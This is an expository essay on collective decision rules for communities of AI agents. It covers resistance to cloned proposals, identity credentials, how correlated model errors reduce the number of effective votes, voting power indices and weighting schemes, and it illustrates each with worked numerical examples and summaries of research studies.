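The economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed the relevant test, independence of clones, in 1987. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. A rule passes if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other option wins.

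The Borda count fails this test. With *m* options, it gives *m* − 1 points for each first place, *m* − 2 for each second place and so on down to zero. Suppose three voters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A, so A wins by 3 points to 2. Someone then proposes B′, a near-duplicate that everyone ranks just below B:

| Ranking | Voters | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
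| A, B, B′ | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| B, B′, A | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Now B wins by 7 points to 6, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under plurality voting, clones tend to have the opposite effect because they split their supporters' votes.

Copeland's method, which AgentCity uses, still picks A here because A beats both B and B′ by three to two. But a duplicate can change the winner when majorities form a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each option has one win, and C might win the tie-break. Adding a duplicate of B would give A a second win, so C could no longer win. Tideman's own method, ranked pairs, avoids this. It accepts the pairwise results from most to least decisive, skipping any that would complete a cycle.

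A voting rule that resists copied voters can still be vulnerable to copied proposals. Suppose voters disagree about A and B under the most responsive version of Conitzer's lottery. Each option wins half the time. If B′ is added just below B on every ballot, A wins only a third of the time, because one of the three pairs the lottery can draw doesn't include A. Ranked pairs resists copied proposals but not copied voters, because extra votes can change the majorities it relies on.

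Tideman's definition of clones is also strict. If one voter in a thousand ranks A between B and B′, then B and B′ are no longer clones, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Language models can produce many variations on a proposal, so a community may still need to merge similar proposals or limit how many each principal can file.

### Tying agents to people and operators

Any of these rules would work better if someone could tell which identities the same party controls. Many websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, but these don't help when the legitimate voters are computers, so a scheme for agents has to establish who controls each one.

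A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person and has only one such credential from the issuer. The issuer might be a government office that checks each applicant's documents. Cryptography lets the holder prove that the credential is valid without giving their name. In one design, the credential produces a single pseudonym for each vote, so a second ballot from the same person shows up as a duplicate. If Ana lent her credential to her six agents, they could cast only one vote between them.

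Issuing one credential per person works for agents that vote as proxies, provided the issuer doesn't give anyone two. It doesn't show that Ana's agent voted as she wished, or that she hasn't sold her credential to Ben. It also doesn't help with agents that vote in their own right, because proof that Ana is one person doesn't determine how many voters her agents count as.

Agent identifiers are names or numbers for the agents themselves. Under ERC-8004, each registered agent gets a blockchain token that links to a public description of what the agent does. The token shows which wallet owns it, but one person can have many wallets. According to Xiong and colleagues, three blockchains had more than 170,000 registered agents by May 2026, but only 3 to 15 percent on each had a valid description and a working service. On Ethereum, one percent of wallets owned 58.5 percent of the agents, and a single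 transaction could register as many as 182. The tokens can also be transferred, so a vote attached to one could be sold with it.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents had reached their final form. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists among its threats a swarm of valid identities controlled by one party. Even with better standards, a registry could check every identity correctly and still not detect that the same party controls them.

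Checking every voter can take a lot of work. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking only selected groups of ballots, just enough to remove the incentive to use false names, and discarding some ballots if the same voter cast more than one in a group. This requires a reliable test of whether two agents are distinct, which is harder to devise for software than for people.

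Voters with separate credentials can also act as one. An attacker who takes over other people's agents can cast their votes using their valid credentials. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) therefore recommends that groups of agents with important approval powers include different operators, legal jurisdictions and software. If Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana each hold a genuine credential but rent the same model, a flaw in that model could affect all four votes.

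## How many independent votes a group of similar models casts

Four people who rent the same model can each hold a valid voting credential, but their agents' four votes may provide little more information than one. In a judgment vote, such as whether a cap on morning hours will shorten the wait, the value of their ballots depends on how often the agents make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

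The main mathematical argument for majority voting on such questions dates from 1785 and is the work of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of *n* voters is right with probability *p*, where *n* is odd. If the voters' errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over every i greater than n/2

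If each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, the chance that a majority of *n* independent voters is right rises toward certainty as *n* grows. With voters who are right 70 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98 percent of the time. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of error, exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For 100 such voters, the limit is about one in 3,000. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With nine voters who are each right 40 percent of the time, the majority is right only 27 percent of the time.

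Voters are independent if, once the right answer is known, learning that one voter missed it doesn't change the probability that another did. Independent voters can still agree often, because good voters are often right. Voters can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. If some questions are harder than others, one voter's error is evidence that the question is hard, so another voter is more likely to get it wrong too.

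### From correlation to effective votes

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a given set of correlated votes. The formula for calculating it comes from survey sampling, where the statistician Leslie Kish used it to correct for respondents who resemble each other.

Write Xᵢ = 1 if voter *i* is right and 0 if not. Each Xᵢ has variance p(1 − p). If every pair of voters has correlation *r*, each pair has covariance r·p(1 − p). The share of *k* voters who are right is the average of the Xᵢ. Adding up the *k* variances and the k(k − 1) covariances and dividing by k² gives its variance, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) states as

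p(1 − p)/k × (1 + (k − 1)r)

For *m* independent voters the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. The two are equal when

m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine voters and an average correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or 2.18 effective votes. As *k* grows, the result approaches 1/r and never passes it:

| Average correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
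| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The formula describes how much the share of correct votes varies, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. Take two groups whose members are right 75 percent of the time on average. In the first group, each member has a 90 percent chance of being right on half of the questions and a 60 percent chance on the other half. In the second, each member has an 80 percent chance on nine questions out of ten and a 30 percent chance on the tenth. The correlation is 0.12 in both groups, so neither can cast more than about eight effective votes. But if both groups are very large, the majority in the first is practically always right, while the majority in the second gets one question in ten wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, correlation only increases the number of voters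 needed for a reliable majority, unless there are questions on which the whole group has a less than even chance of being right, where adding voters doesn't correct the majority.

### Different models, same mistakes

Using models from different companies might make a group's votes more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. Because two good models agree whenever both are right, they measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the wrong answers matched 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent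 by chance.

Some of this agreement reflects the questions, since a tempting wrong option would also attract many people, and the study's baseline of random choice doesn't account for that. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong.

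Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3 percent right, against 90.5 percent for the best model alone. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they agreed, the groups matched ability more closely than vendor.

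Forecasts look even more alike, though some of the similarity may come from how error is measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Because the outcome is the same for every model, two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring each trading call by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek as right or wrong. The correlation was 0.96, so the three models cast 1.03 effective votes. Their majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, while a majority of three independent voters, each as accurate as these models individually, would have been right 64.9 percent of the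 time.

### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the Kish formula to a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. The models said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labeled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

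The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives the 2.18 votes above. All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, whereas the expected number for independent voters is less than one. Kohli then repeated the test on 1,000 items from each of three other datasets. SNLI uses the same task with other sentences. In AlphaNLI, models choose which of two hypotheses better explains a situation, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two chatbot responses.

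| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Prediction for independent voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each model keeps its own typical errors but makes them independently. On MNLI, the real panel fell 22 percentage points short of the simulated one. Differences in item difficulty explain little of this gap. When Kohli let the simulated voters do worse on items that had divided the human labelers, the gap shrank by only 6.8 percent, or 13.5 percent with a finer measure of difficulty.

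The panel did beat its members' average accuracy, which was about 67.5 percent on MNLI, so voting still helps when no one knows which model is best. Finding the best model takes a set of questions with known answers, and the best model can differ between tasks. Qwen3-32B led on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on SNLI.

All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI items, and they were wrong on 9.1 percent of them. If the models had voted independently, their unanimous votes would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

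For comparison, Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten of the hundred available labels for each item. These panels cast between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the first three datasets, about twice as many as the models. But no actual panel of ten people answered all the questions. The scoring also favors the humans, because it counts the most common human answer to each item as correct, so people as a group can't be wrong.

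Changing the setup made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options or adding some randomness left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 independent votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. A panel of seven models, the best from each family, provided 1.93 votes. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The first five models provided 1.96 votes on average. Dropping Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

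Kohli also tried to recover the lost accuracy by weighting the votes. One method estimates each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without seeing the right answers. It scored 70.7 percent on MNLI, below a plain majority. Weighting models by their known accuracy gave 72.2 percent. Across the four datasets, neither method closed more than 11 percent of the gap to independent voting. A third method, which gives less weight to models whose errors overlap with others', closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

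Weighting can work better with a different group of models. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) combined nine small models chosen to differ in size, subject and family. They also learned each model's reliability from agreement alone, but they used how strongly it favored each option instead of only its top choice. The group scored 76.9 percent on 1,560 questions, 2.0 points above its best member. According to the paper, the fuller ballots improved on a plain majority vote by 8.4 points, and the weights added another 5.5. Kohli's panel may therefore have been limited partly by its one-word ballots, which left out how strongly each model favored each option.

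Picking models for their differences can also help a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well the responses of two models compress together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed as one file. They used 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts to choose teams of five, then tested the teams on unrelated questions. The teams chosen for difference gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than teams of similar ability, and slightly more right ones. Some of the avoided errors became abstentions, because a team gave no answer unless three members agreed.

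### Asking the same model again

Repeated votes by one model overlap even more than votes by different models. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject 1,557 items: factual claims, worked math solutions, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted on each item once with randomness turned off and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes.

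They report a different kind of correlation from Kohli's. They assume that each vote comes from a hidden score and is wrong when that score passes a cutoff. The *latent* correlation, ρ, is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores. The correlation *r* in the Kish formula is between their right-or-wrong results, and it is lower because reducing a score to right or wrong discards information.

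For repeated votes by one model, the median latent correlation was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority of three such votes barely reduced the errors. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.58 on items that deserved approval and 0.60 on items that didn't. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference between same-family and cross-family pairs. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that a shared maker or architecture did matter on their leaderboards, as did accuracy.

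Fortuna and Bertalanič explain why asking a model the same question again helps so little. For any question, a model has a certain chance of giving each possible answer. With more samples, the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether it is right or wrong. They measured plain correlations between 0.53 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.78, using 13 open-weight models and teams of up to 30 copies. Going from two copies to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. More randomness didn't help the one model they tested it on, because the extra variety consisted of wrong answers.

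Most of those models had to answer before explaining themselves. Two models in the study reason first, and one gained 7.2 points from voting among 30 copies while the other gained 2.8. A model that reasons can reach an answer by several routes and make mistakes at different steps, so a vote can correct more of them. Similarly, when Li and Hai let five models reason about factual claims, the same-model latent correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.80, though with a wide margin of error. The evidence on correlation between different models is mixed. Reasoning lowered the estimates for 11 open-weight models, made no clear difference for eight leading commercial ones, and raised the correlation in Kohli's panel.

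### The error of a very large majority

Li and Hai's model also shows how far voting could reduce errors if there were no limit on the number of voters. Each voter's hidden score is

√ρ · W + √(1 − ρ) · εᵢ

where *W* is a part that all voters share and εᵢ is the voter's own part. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the familiar bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Write Φ(x) for the chance that such a variable falls below *x*. A voter with accuracy *p* is right when its score stays below the cutoff Φ⁻¹(p).

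In a very large group, half of the voters have an εᵢ above zero and half below. The voters' own parts therefore cancel in the majority, and only the shared part can make it wrong. This happens when √ρ · W exceeds the cutoff, which has probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

For accuracy 0.8, the cutoff is 0.842. With ρ = 0.58, √ρ is 0.762, and dividing the cutoff by √ρ gives 1.105. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.105 about 13.5 percent of the time, which is the error rate of a majority vote among an unlimited number of voters from different families. One voter is wrong 20 percent of the time, so adding voters removes only about a third of the error. A majority of nine independent voters with the same accuracy would be wrong 2 percent of the time.

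The result depends heavily on the correlation. The final error would range from about 4 to 18 percent across the middle 90 percent of the correlations that Li and Hai measured between families. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu derived the same kind of limit a few months earlier in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026).

The Kish formula needs a plain correlation, so the latent correlation of 0.58 has to be converted first. At accuracy 0.8, it corresponds to a plain correlation of about 0.35, which gives an upper limit of about 2.8 effective votes. Using 0.58 directly would give a limit of 1.7. The converted figure is close to the 0.33 to 0.44 that Kohli measured directly, on other tasks and mostly with other models.

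### Setting the threshold by the cost of mistakes

A simple majority treats both kinds of mistake alike, but accepting a bad proposal may do far more harm than rejecting a good one. Li and Hai account for this with a number κ, the ratio of bad to good proposals multiplied by the ratio of the harm from accepting a bad one to the harm from rejecting a good one. If one in five proposed changes to the market's scheduling program is bad, and accepting a bad change does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, κ is (0.2 / 0.8) × 10 = 2.5. The expected loss is the share of good proposals rejected plus κ times the share of bad proposals accepted, so a proposal should need more approvals when κ is higher.

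Correlated errors weaken the protection of a high approval threshold. Suppose five agents must all approve a proposal, and each wrongly approves a bad one 25 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five approve a bad proposal about 0.1 percent of the time. At a latent correlation of 0.5, that rises to nearly 4 percent.

A unanimous yes should sometimes reduce confidence. If models tend to err together more on bad proposals than on good ones, nine approvals out of nine can be weaker evidence than eight out of nine, because a shared mistake would produce complete agreement. Li and Hai calculated an example of this and found that some pairs of models had higher correlations on bad items.

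They estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items and tested different thresholds on the other half. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100). Choosing thresholds based on the loss from each kind of mistake, while treating the voters as independent, lowered this to 52.50. Also accounting for correlation lowered it to 50.77, so more than four fifths of the improvement came from considering the losses. A community that can't measure correlations would still gain a lot by setting its threshold according to which mistake is worse.

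### When wrong answers scatter

When there are more than two options, wrong votes can split among several answers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Suppose each voter picks the right answer 40 percent of the time. A large group is almost always wrong if the other 60 percent all goes to one wrong answer, but almost always right if it splits evenly between two, giving each 30 percent. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (2026) proves that this contrast holds whenever accuracy is between one third and one half.

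*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for estimating the advantage. With four options, accuracy 0.5 and evenly scattered errors, each wrong answer gets one sixth of the votes. The right answer gets three times as many votes as any wrong one, so voting works roughly as it would for voters with accuracy 0.75 choosing between two options.

This is why the Kish formula can't predict how well a plurality vote will do. Its only input is a list of which voters were right and wrong, but the outcome also depends on how the wrong votes divide, as *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out. Open-ended calculations allow many different mistakes, which may be part of why the reasoning models gained from voting. Multiple-choice tests often include one especially attractive wrong option, as the Colombian law questions seem to have done.

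Errors in numerical estimates can also cancel when one voter guesses too high and another too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging repeated guesses from one model barely helped because they tended to be wrong in the same direction. Averaging guesses from five models by different developers gave a typical error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best of the five alone. On questions with a single correct answer, however, teams of different models in the same study did worse than their strongest member.

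### Votes on rules

These results apply to forecasts of what a rule will do. If the market's ten agents share one base model and all predict that a cap will shorten the morning wait, their ten forecasts are little better evidence than one or two would be. But the tests above gave every voter the same question and evidence, so they don't show how much agents with different memories would add.

There is no answer key for whether a cap is fair or worth its cost to Ana, so nobody can say which votes are errors, and the formulas for correlated errors can't be applied. Researchers can still measure how often models agree on such questions. The closest evidence is *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked 105 models to make choices with no right answer. When the models had to name a tree in one word, 94 percent of the answers were oak. For a painter, 59 percent were Picasso, but Vincent van Gogh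 was more common when the models could answer at any length. Models can thus agree strongly even when no answer is correct, and on some questions the form of the ballot changes which answer they favor. Naming a tree has no consequences, though, so the result can't show how agents would vote on a rule that costs their principals money.

Rules also often have several acceptable versions, which can split the vote just as cloned proposals do. If 60 percent of agents prefer a workable rule but divide evenly between two wordings, each wording gets 30 percent, and an unworkable rule with 40 percent wins under plurality voting. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) proves that adding agents would only make this outcome more certain.

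Agreement between proxies is especially hard to interpret. If Ben's and Dana's agents vote the same way, the two people may want the same thing, or their shared model may have misrepresented both of them in the same direction. Near-unanimous votes among simulated agents raise the same doubt. For proxies, at least, researchers could check by asking each person how they would have voted and counting how often proxies on the same model make the same error. The studies above did not measure this correlation because they scored votes against facts, test answers or the majority label of strangers.

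## Whether votes that move together should count for less

If agents on one base model make the same mistakes, it may seem sensible to give each of their votes less weight. Suppose five agents, each right 70 percent of the time, vote on whether the cap will shorten the morning wait. Three agents on the same model vote yes, and two agents on two other models vote no. If all five made their mistakes independently, yes would have a 70 percent chance of being correct. If the three always voted alike, they would amount to one voter against two, so the chance would fall to 30 percent and the majority should lose.

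The general argument for discounting similar votes on a judgment has four steps:

1. The purpose of the vote is to find the right answer.
2. A ballot helps only if it adds evidence that the other ballots don't already contain.
3. Agents on the same model tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Their ballots should therefore count for less than the same number of independent ballots.

The measured correlations support step 3, but the discount must be based on shared mistakes, because discounting all agreement would also take weight from voters who agree because they are right. The discount changes the result only if some voters overlap more than others. If every pair is equally correlated, everyone loses the same share of their weight.

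Now suppose thirty people each send a proxy to vote on who may use the morning hours, and all thirty proxies run on one model. Here the argument goes differently:

1. The purpose of the vote is to give everyone with a stake a share in the decision.
2. A person is entitled to that share because of the stake, whatever information the ballot adds.
3. A person's stake doesn't shrink because someone else wants the same thing or rents the same software.
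4. Each person's ballot should therefore count in full.

If the thirty votes had the same average correlation as Kohli's nine-model panel, the Kish formula would count them as 2.4 effective votes, so three people with unrelated software could outvote all thirty.

A large group of like-minded people can outvote everyone else every time, which is a serious problem for people in Chen's or Dana's position. But discounting similar votes is a poor remedy because it also takes weight from like-minded minorities. A higher threshold or a guaranteed minimum of machine hours would protect people like Chen and Dana more directly.

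### Voting weight and voting power

Discounts change a voter's weight, the number of votes the voter casts. Voting power is the ability to change the result, and it can differ greatly from weight. In *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, Banzhaf (1968) measures power by listing every possible combination of votes and counting those in which a voter could change the result by voting the other way. The Banzhaf index usually expresses each voter's count as a share of the total for all voters.

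In the computing market, the other three principals can vote yes or no in eight combinations. With one vote per instance and a simple majority, Ana's six votes decide the outcome in all eight, which makes her a dictator in the technical sense. Ben therefore has no power, even though he has a fifth of the votes.

If the market instead weights each principal's vote by the square root of their number of agents, the weights are 2.45, 1.41, 1 and 1, and a proposal needs more than 2.93 to pass. Ana then loses only if the other three all vote against her. Her vote therefore decides the outcome in six of the eight combinations of the others' votes, while each of the other principals has a deciding vote in two. Ana has 42 percent of the weight but 6 of the 12 deciding votes, or 50 percent of the power.

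| Votes and threshold | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per instance, simple majority | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One per instance, seven of ten | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| One per instance, eight of ten | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Square-root weights, simple majority | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| One per principal, simple majority | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Ben's extra agent gives him more power than Chen under only one of these rules. Raising the threshold reduces Ana's power without changing anyone's weight, although she can still block every proposal when the threshold is seven or eight votes out of ten. Square-root weights restrain her only while she has few agents. If she started six more agents, her weight would rise to 3.46, more than the other three's combined 3.41, and she would be a dictator again.

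The index measures the power that the rules create, assuming all combinations of votes are equally likely. Banzhaf distinguishes this from actual influence, which also depends on how people tend to vote. New York's highest court adopted the measure for county boards, where small towns could have votes but no way to affect a decision. For agents, the calculation has to treat all those under the same control as one voter. If it treated the market's ten agents as separate voters, each would have 10 percent of the power, and the result wouldn't show Ana's dictatorship.

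### How much weight a bloc should have

Square-root weights go back to the British scientist Lionel Penrose. According to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*, he proposed them in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly. The rule applies when groups of different sizes each send one representative, who casts an undivided vote for whatever most members want. It is meant to give every member of every group the same power.

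A member's power is the chance of deciding the bloc's vote, multiplied by the chance that the bloc's vote decides the final result. If *n* members vote independently and are equally likely to say yes or no, each has a chance of about

√(2 / (πn))

of deciding the bloc's vote. That is 8 percent in a bloc of 100 and 0.8 percent in a bloc of 10,000. To make up for this, a bloc with a hundred times as many members needs ten times the power. In a large council where no bloc dominates, power is roughly proportional to weight, so square-root weights come close to achieving this. The approximation can fail badly in a small council. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. The first three have equal power and the fourth has none.

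Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the voting weights that maximize total benefit rather than equalize power. They find that a bloc's weight should equal its expected surplus, meaning the number of members who agree with their representative's vote minus the number who disagree. If 62 of 100 members agree, the surplus is 24.

To see how the surplus depends on size, they divide each bloc into *N* blocks of *p* people. People in the same block always want the same thing, and different blocks are independent. Up to a constant factor, the bloc's weight is then

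p × Σ |2x − N| · C(N, x) / 2ᴺ, summed over x from 0 to N

where *x* is the number of blocks in favor. If every person is a separate block, the weight grows with the square root of the bloc's size, at about 0.8√n. If everyone in the bloc wants the same thing, the weight is *n*. It also grows in proportion to size if large and small blocs are divided into the same number of blocks.

When six people want the same thing, the sixth gains as much from getting it as the first, so agreement adds to a bloc's weight in a vote about interests. Shared errors, however, make votes less valuable when the group is voting on a judgment.

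The formula counts people with a stake rather than agents. Ana's six agents serve one person, so her weight should be 1. If she were buying time for six research groups and had a single vote for all of them, her weight should be 1.875 when the groups' wishes are independent and 6 when they always coincide.

The voting weights that maximize total benefit can leave some people with no power. In Barberà and Jackson's example of three blocs with one, one and seven independent members, those weights are 1, 1 and about 2.19, so the large bloc decides every vote. A community that wants Chen and Dana to have some say may have to accept a lower total benefit. Alternatively, it can let all members vote directly, which removes the need to weight blocs.

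Whether square-root or proportional weights suit a real population depends on how people vote. Banzhaf assumed that all combinations of votes are equally likely and calculated that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the power of a voter elsewhere in the country in presidential elections. Gelman and colleagues tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it. Large electorates produced far fewer close results than it predicts, and the chance of casting a decisive vote fell roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. They conclude that proportional weights are basically fair and that square-root weights give people in large blocs too little power.

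A shared bias can explain this pattern. *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond* (Kirsch, 2007) models this by giving each proposal a bias *Z* between −1 and 1, so that every member votes yes with probability (1 + *Z*)/2. In a large bloc, the expected surplus is about *n* times the average absolute value of *Z*. If all values of *Z* are equally likely, a bloc of 10,000 has an expected surplus of about 5,000, compared with about 80 if its members vote independently. For large enough blocs, even a weak bias makes the fair weight proportional to size, provided the bias doesn't weaken as the bloc grows.

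### When a shared model distorts what people want

Kirsch notes that such a bias could come from common interests, pressure by a powerful group, or one person's influence over the media. The formula treats these causes alike. The cause matters for proxies, because a shared model can make thirty ballots agree when the thirty people don't. If a community estimated the surplus from those ballots, it would give the group extra weight because of an error in its software.

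Suppose 12 of the 30 people want an auction and 18 don't. Their shared model is biased toward auctions, so six of the opponents' proxies vote for one. The count is 18 to 12 in favor, the reverse of what the people want. If the community halves the weight of all 30 votes, the count becomes 9 to 6, which is still wrong, and the 30 people have less influence in any vote that includes others.

There is still an argument for some discount. Barberà and Jackson give less weight to a representative whose vote doesn't track the members' wishes, because that vote is weak evidence of who would benefit. Suppose a representative votes with the members' majority with probability *q*, however large that majority is. The expected surplus is then multiplied by 2*q* − 1. A bloc of thirty people who all want the same thing would have a weight of 15 at *q* = 0.75 and no weight at *q* = 0.5.

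That may be the best use of an unreliable vote when no other information is available, but it penalizes people for a fault in their software. Usually the community can ask them instead. It could check a random sample of the thirty ballots with their owners, estimate how many opponents' votes the model had switched, and hold the vote again if the error was large enough to matter. This addresses the distortion without treating anyone's interests as less important.

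Weights are even less useful when one model serves people in every bloc. The result on efficient weights assumes that different blocs' preferences are independent. Otherwise, as Barberà and Jackson point out, each bloc's vote also carries information about the others, and the best rule may not be a weighted vote. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) finds that when a bias crosses bloc boundaries, almost any weights are close to optimal in very large populations. In *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021), some optimal weights are negative, so a bloc's yes would count against a proposal. Both papers look for weights that bring the council's result close to the popular vote, so if the proxies have already distorted that vote, even the best weights would reproduce the distortion.

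### Weighting voters by similarity

A community could also measure how similar voters are and reduce the weight of those who resemble many others. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, develop this idea for news feeds, where someone might post thousands of versions of one claim. Their method starts with a measure of distance between any two posts:

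1. Choose a radius and link all posts that are no further apart than that.
2. Put linked posts with exactly the same neighbors in one class.
3. Give every class the same total weight and divide it equally among the members.
4. Repeat this for every radius up to a fixed limit, and average the results.

This is the simplest version of the method, and it could work for voters too. Suppose Ana runs 100 agents, Chen runs one that is very different from all of them, and the limit is 1. If every radius up to the limit counts equally, Chen's share of the weight depends on how far apart Ana's agents are:

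| Distance between any two of Ana's agents | Chen's share |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact copies) | 50% |
| 0.2 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 6% |
| More than 1 | 1% |

At a distance of 0.2, Chen would still have 40 percent even if Ana ran a million agents. But if she makes her agents different enough, she gets almost all the weight. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can escape the limit by producing genuinely dissimilar posts. Escaping it is easier with voters, because only their ballots have to stay the same. Ana could give each agent its own writing style, hobbies and reading list without changing the instruction on how to vote.

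Weighting votes by compressibility has the same weakness. A voter's weight would depend on how much its memory adds to a compressed file of everyone else's. An exact copy would add almost nothing. But random digits can't be compressed, so putting a few pages of them in each copy's memory would make that copy look more distinctive than a person with unusual opinions.

Comparing ballots instead of memories would prevent these tricks but create a worse problem. In a yes-or-no vote, all yes ballots are identical and so are all no ballots, so each side would get half the weight and a vote of 29 to 1 would be a tie. If the comparison covered many votes, an operator could let its copies disagree on questions it didn't care about and have them vote together on the one that mattered.

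The weights also depend on the measure of distance, which Berriaud and colleagues leave open and say people should agree on transparently. In a vote, the choice of measure could decide who wins, so voters would have reason to fight over it. Similarity weighting is easier to defend when it applies to things other than voters. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, suggest it for tasks in a benchmark and for the questions voters answer in voting-advice apps. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) applies it to the alternatives that people compare, where giving less weight to a near-duplicate doesn't reduce anyone's vote.

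### Caps per model or operator

A cap on the combined weight of agents that share a model avoids the need to measure distance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, use one in a system where agents answer the same question and the system combines their answers. If *m* agents with equal weight run on one model, together they count for at most

1 + 0.15(√m − 1)

times as much as one of them. Three agents count as 1.11 votes and thirty as 1.67. The system also tries to include at least three models among the answers it combines. On competition mathematics problems, with three of ten agents under an attacker's control, it got 62 percent right on average, compared with 54 percent for the best alternative. Results on emotion labeling and programming were mixed. These tests don't show how much the cap contributed, because the system also tracks each agent's past performance and screens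 answers for signs of manipulation.

For judgments, such a cap is a reasonable rough correction, but it misses errors that different models share. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pairs came from different companies. The cap also requires a reliable record of which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues assume a registry can supply this record, but on the three blockchains described earlier, at most 15 percent of registered agents had both a valid description and a working service.

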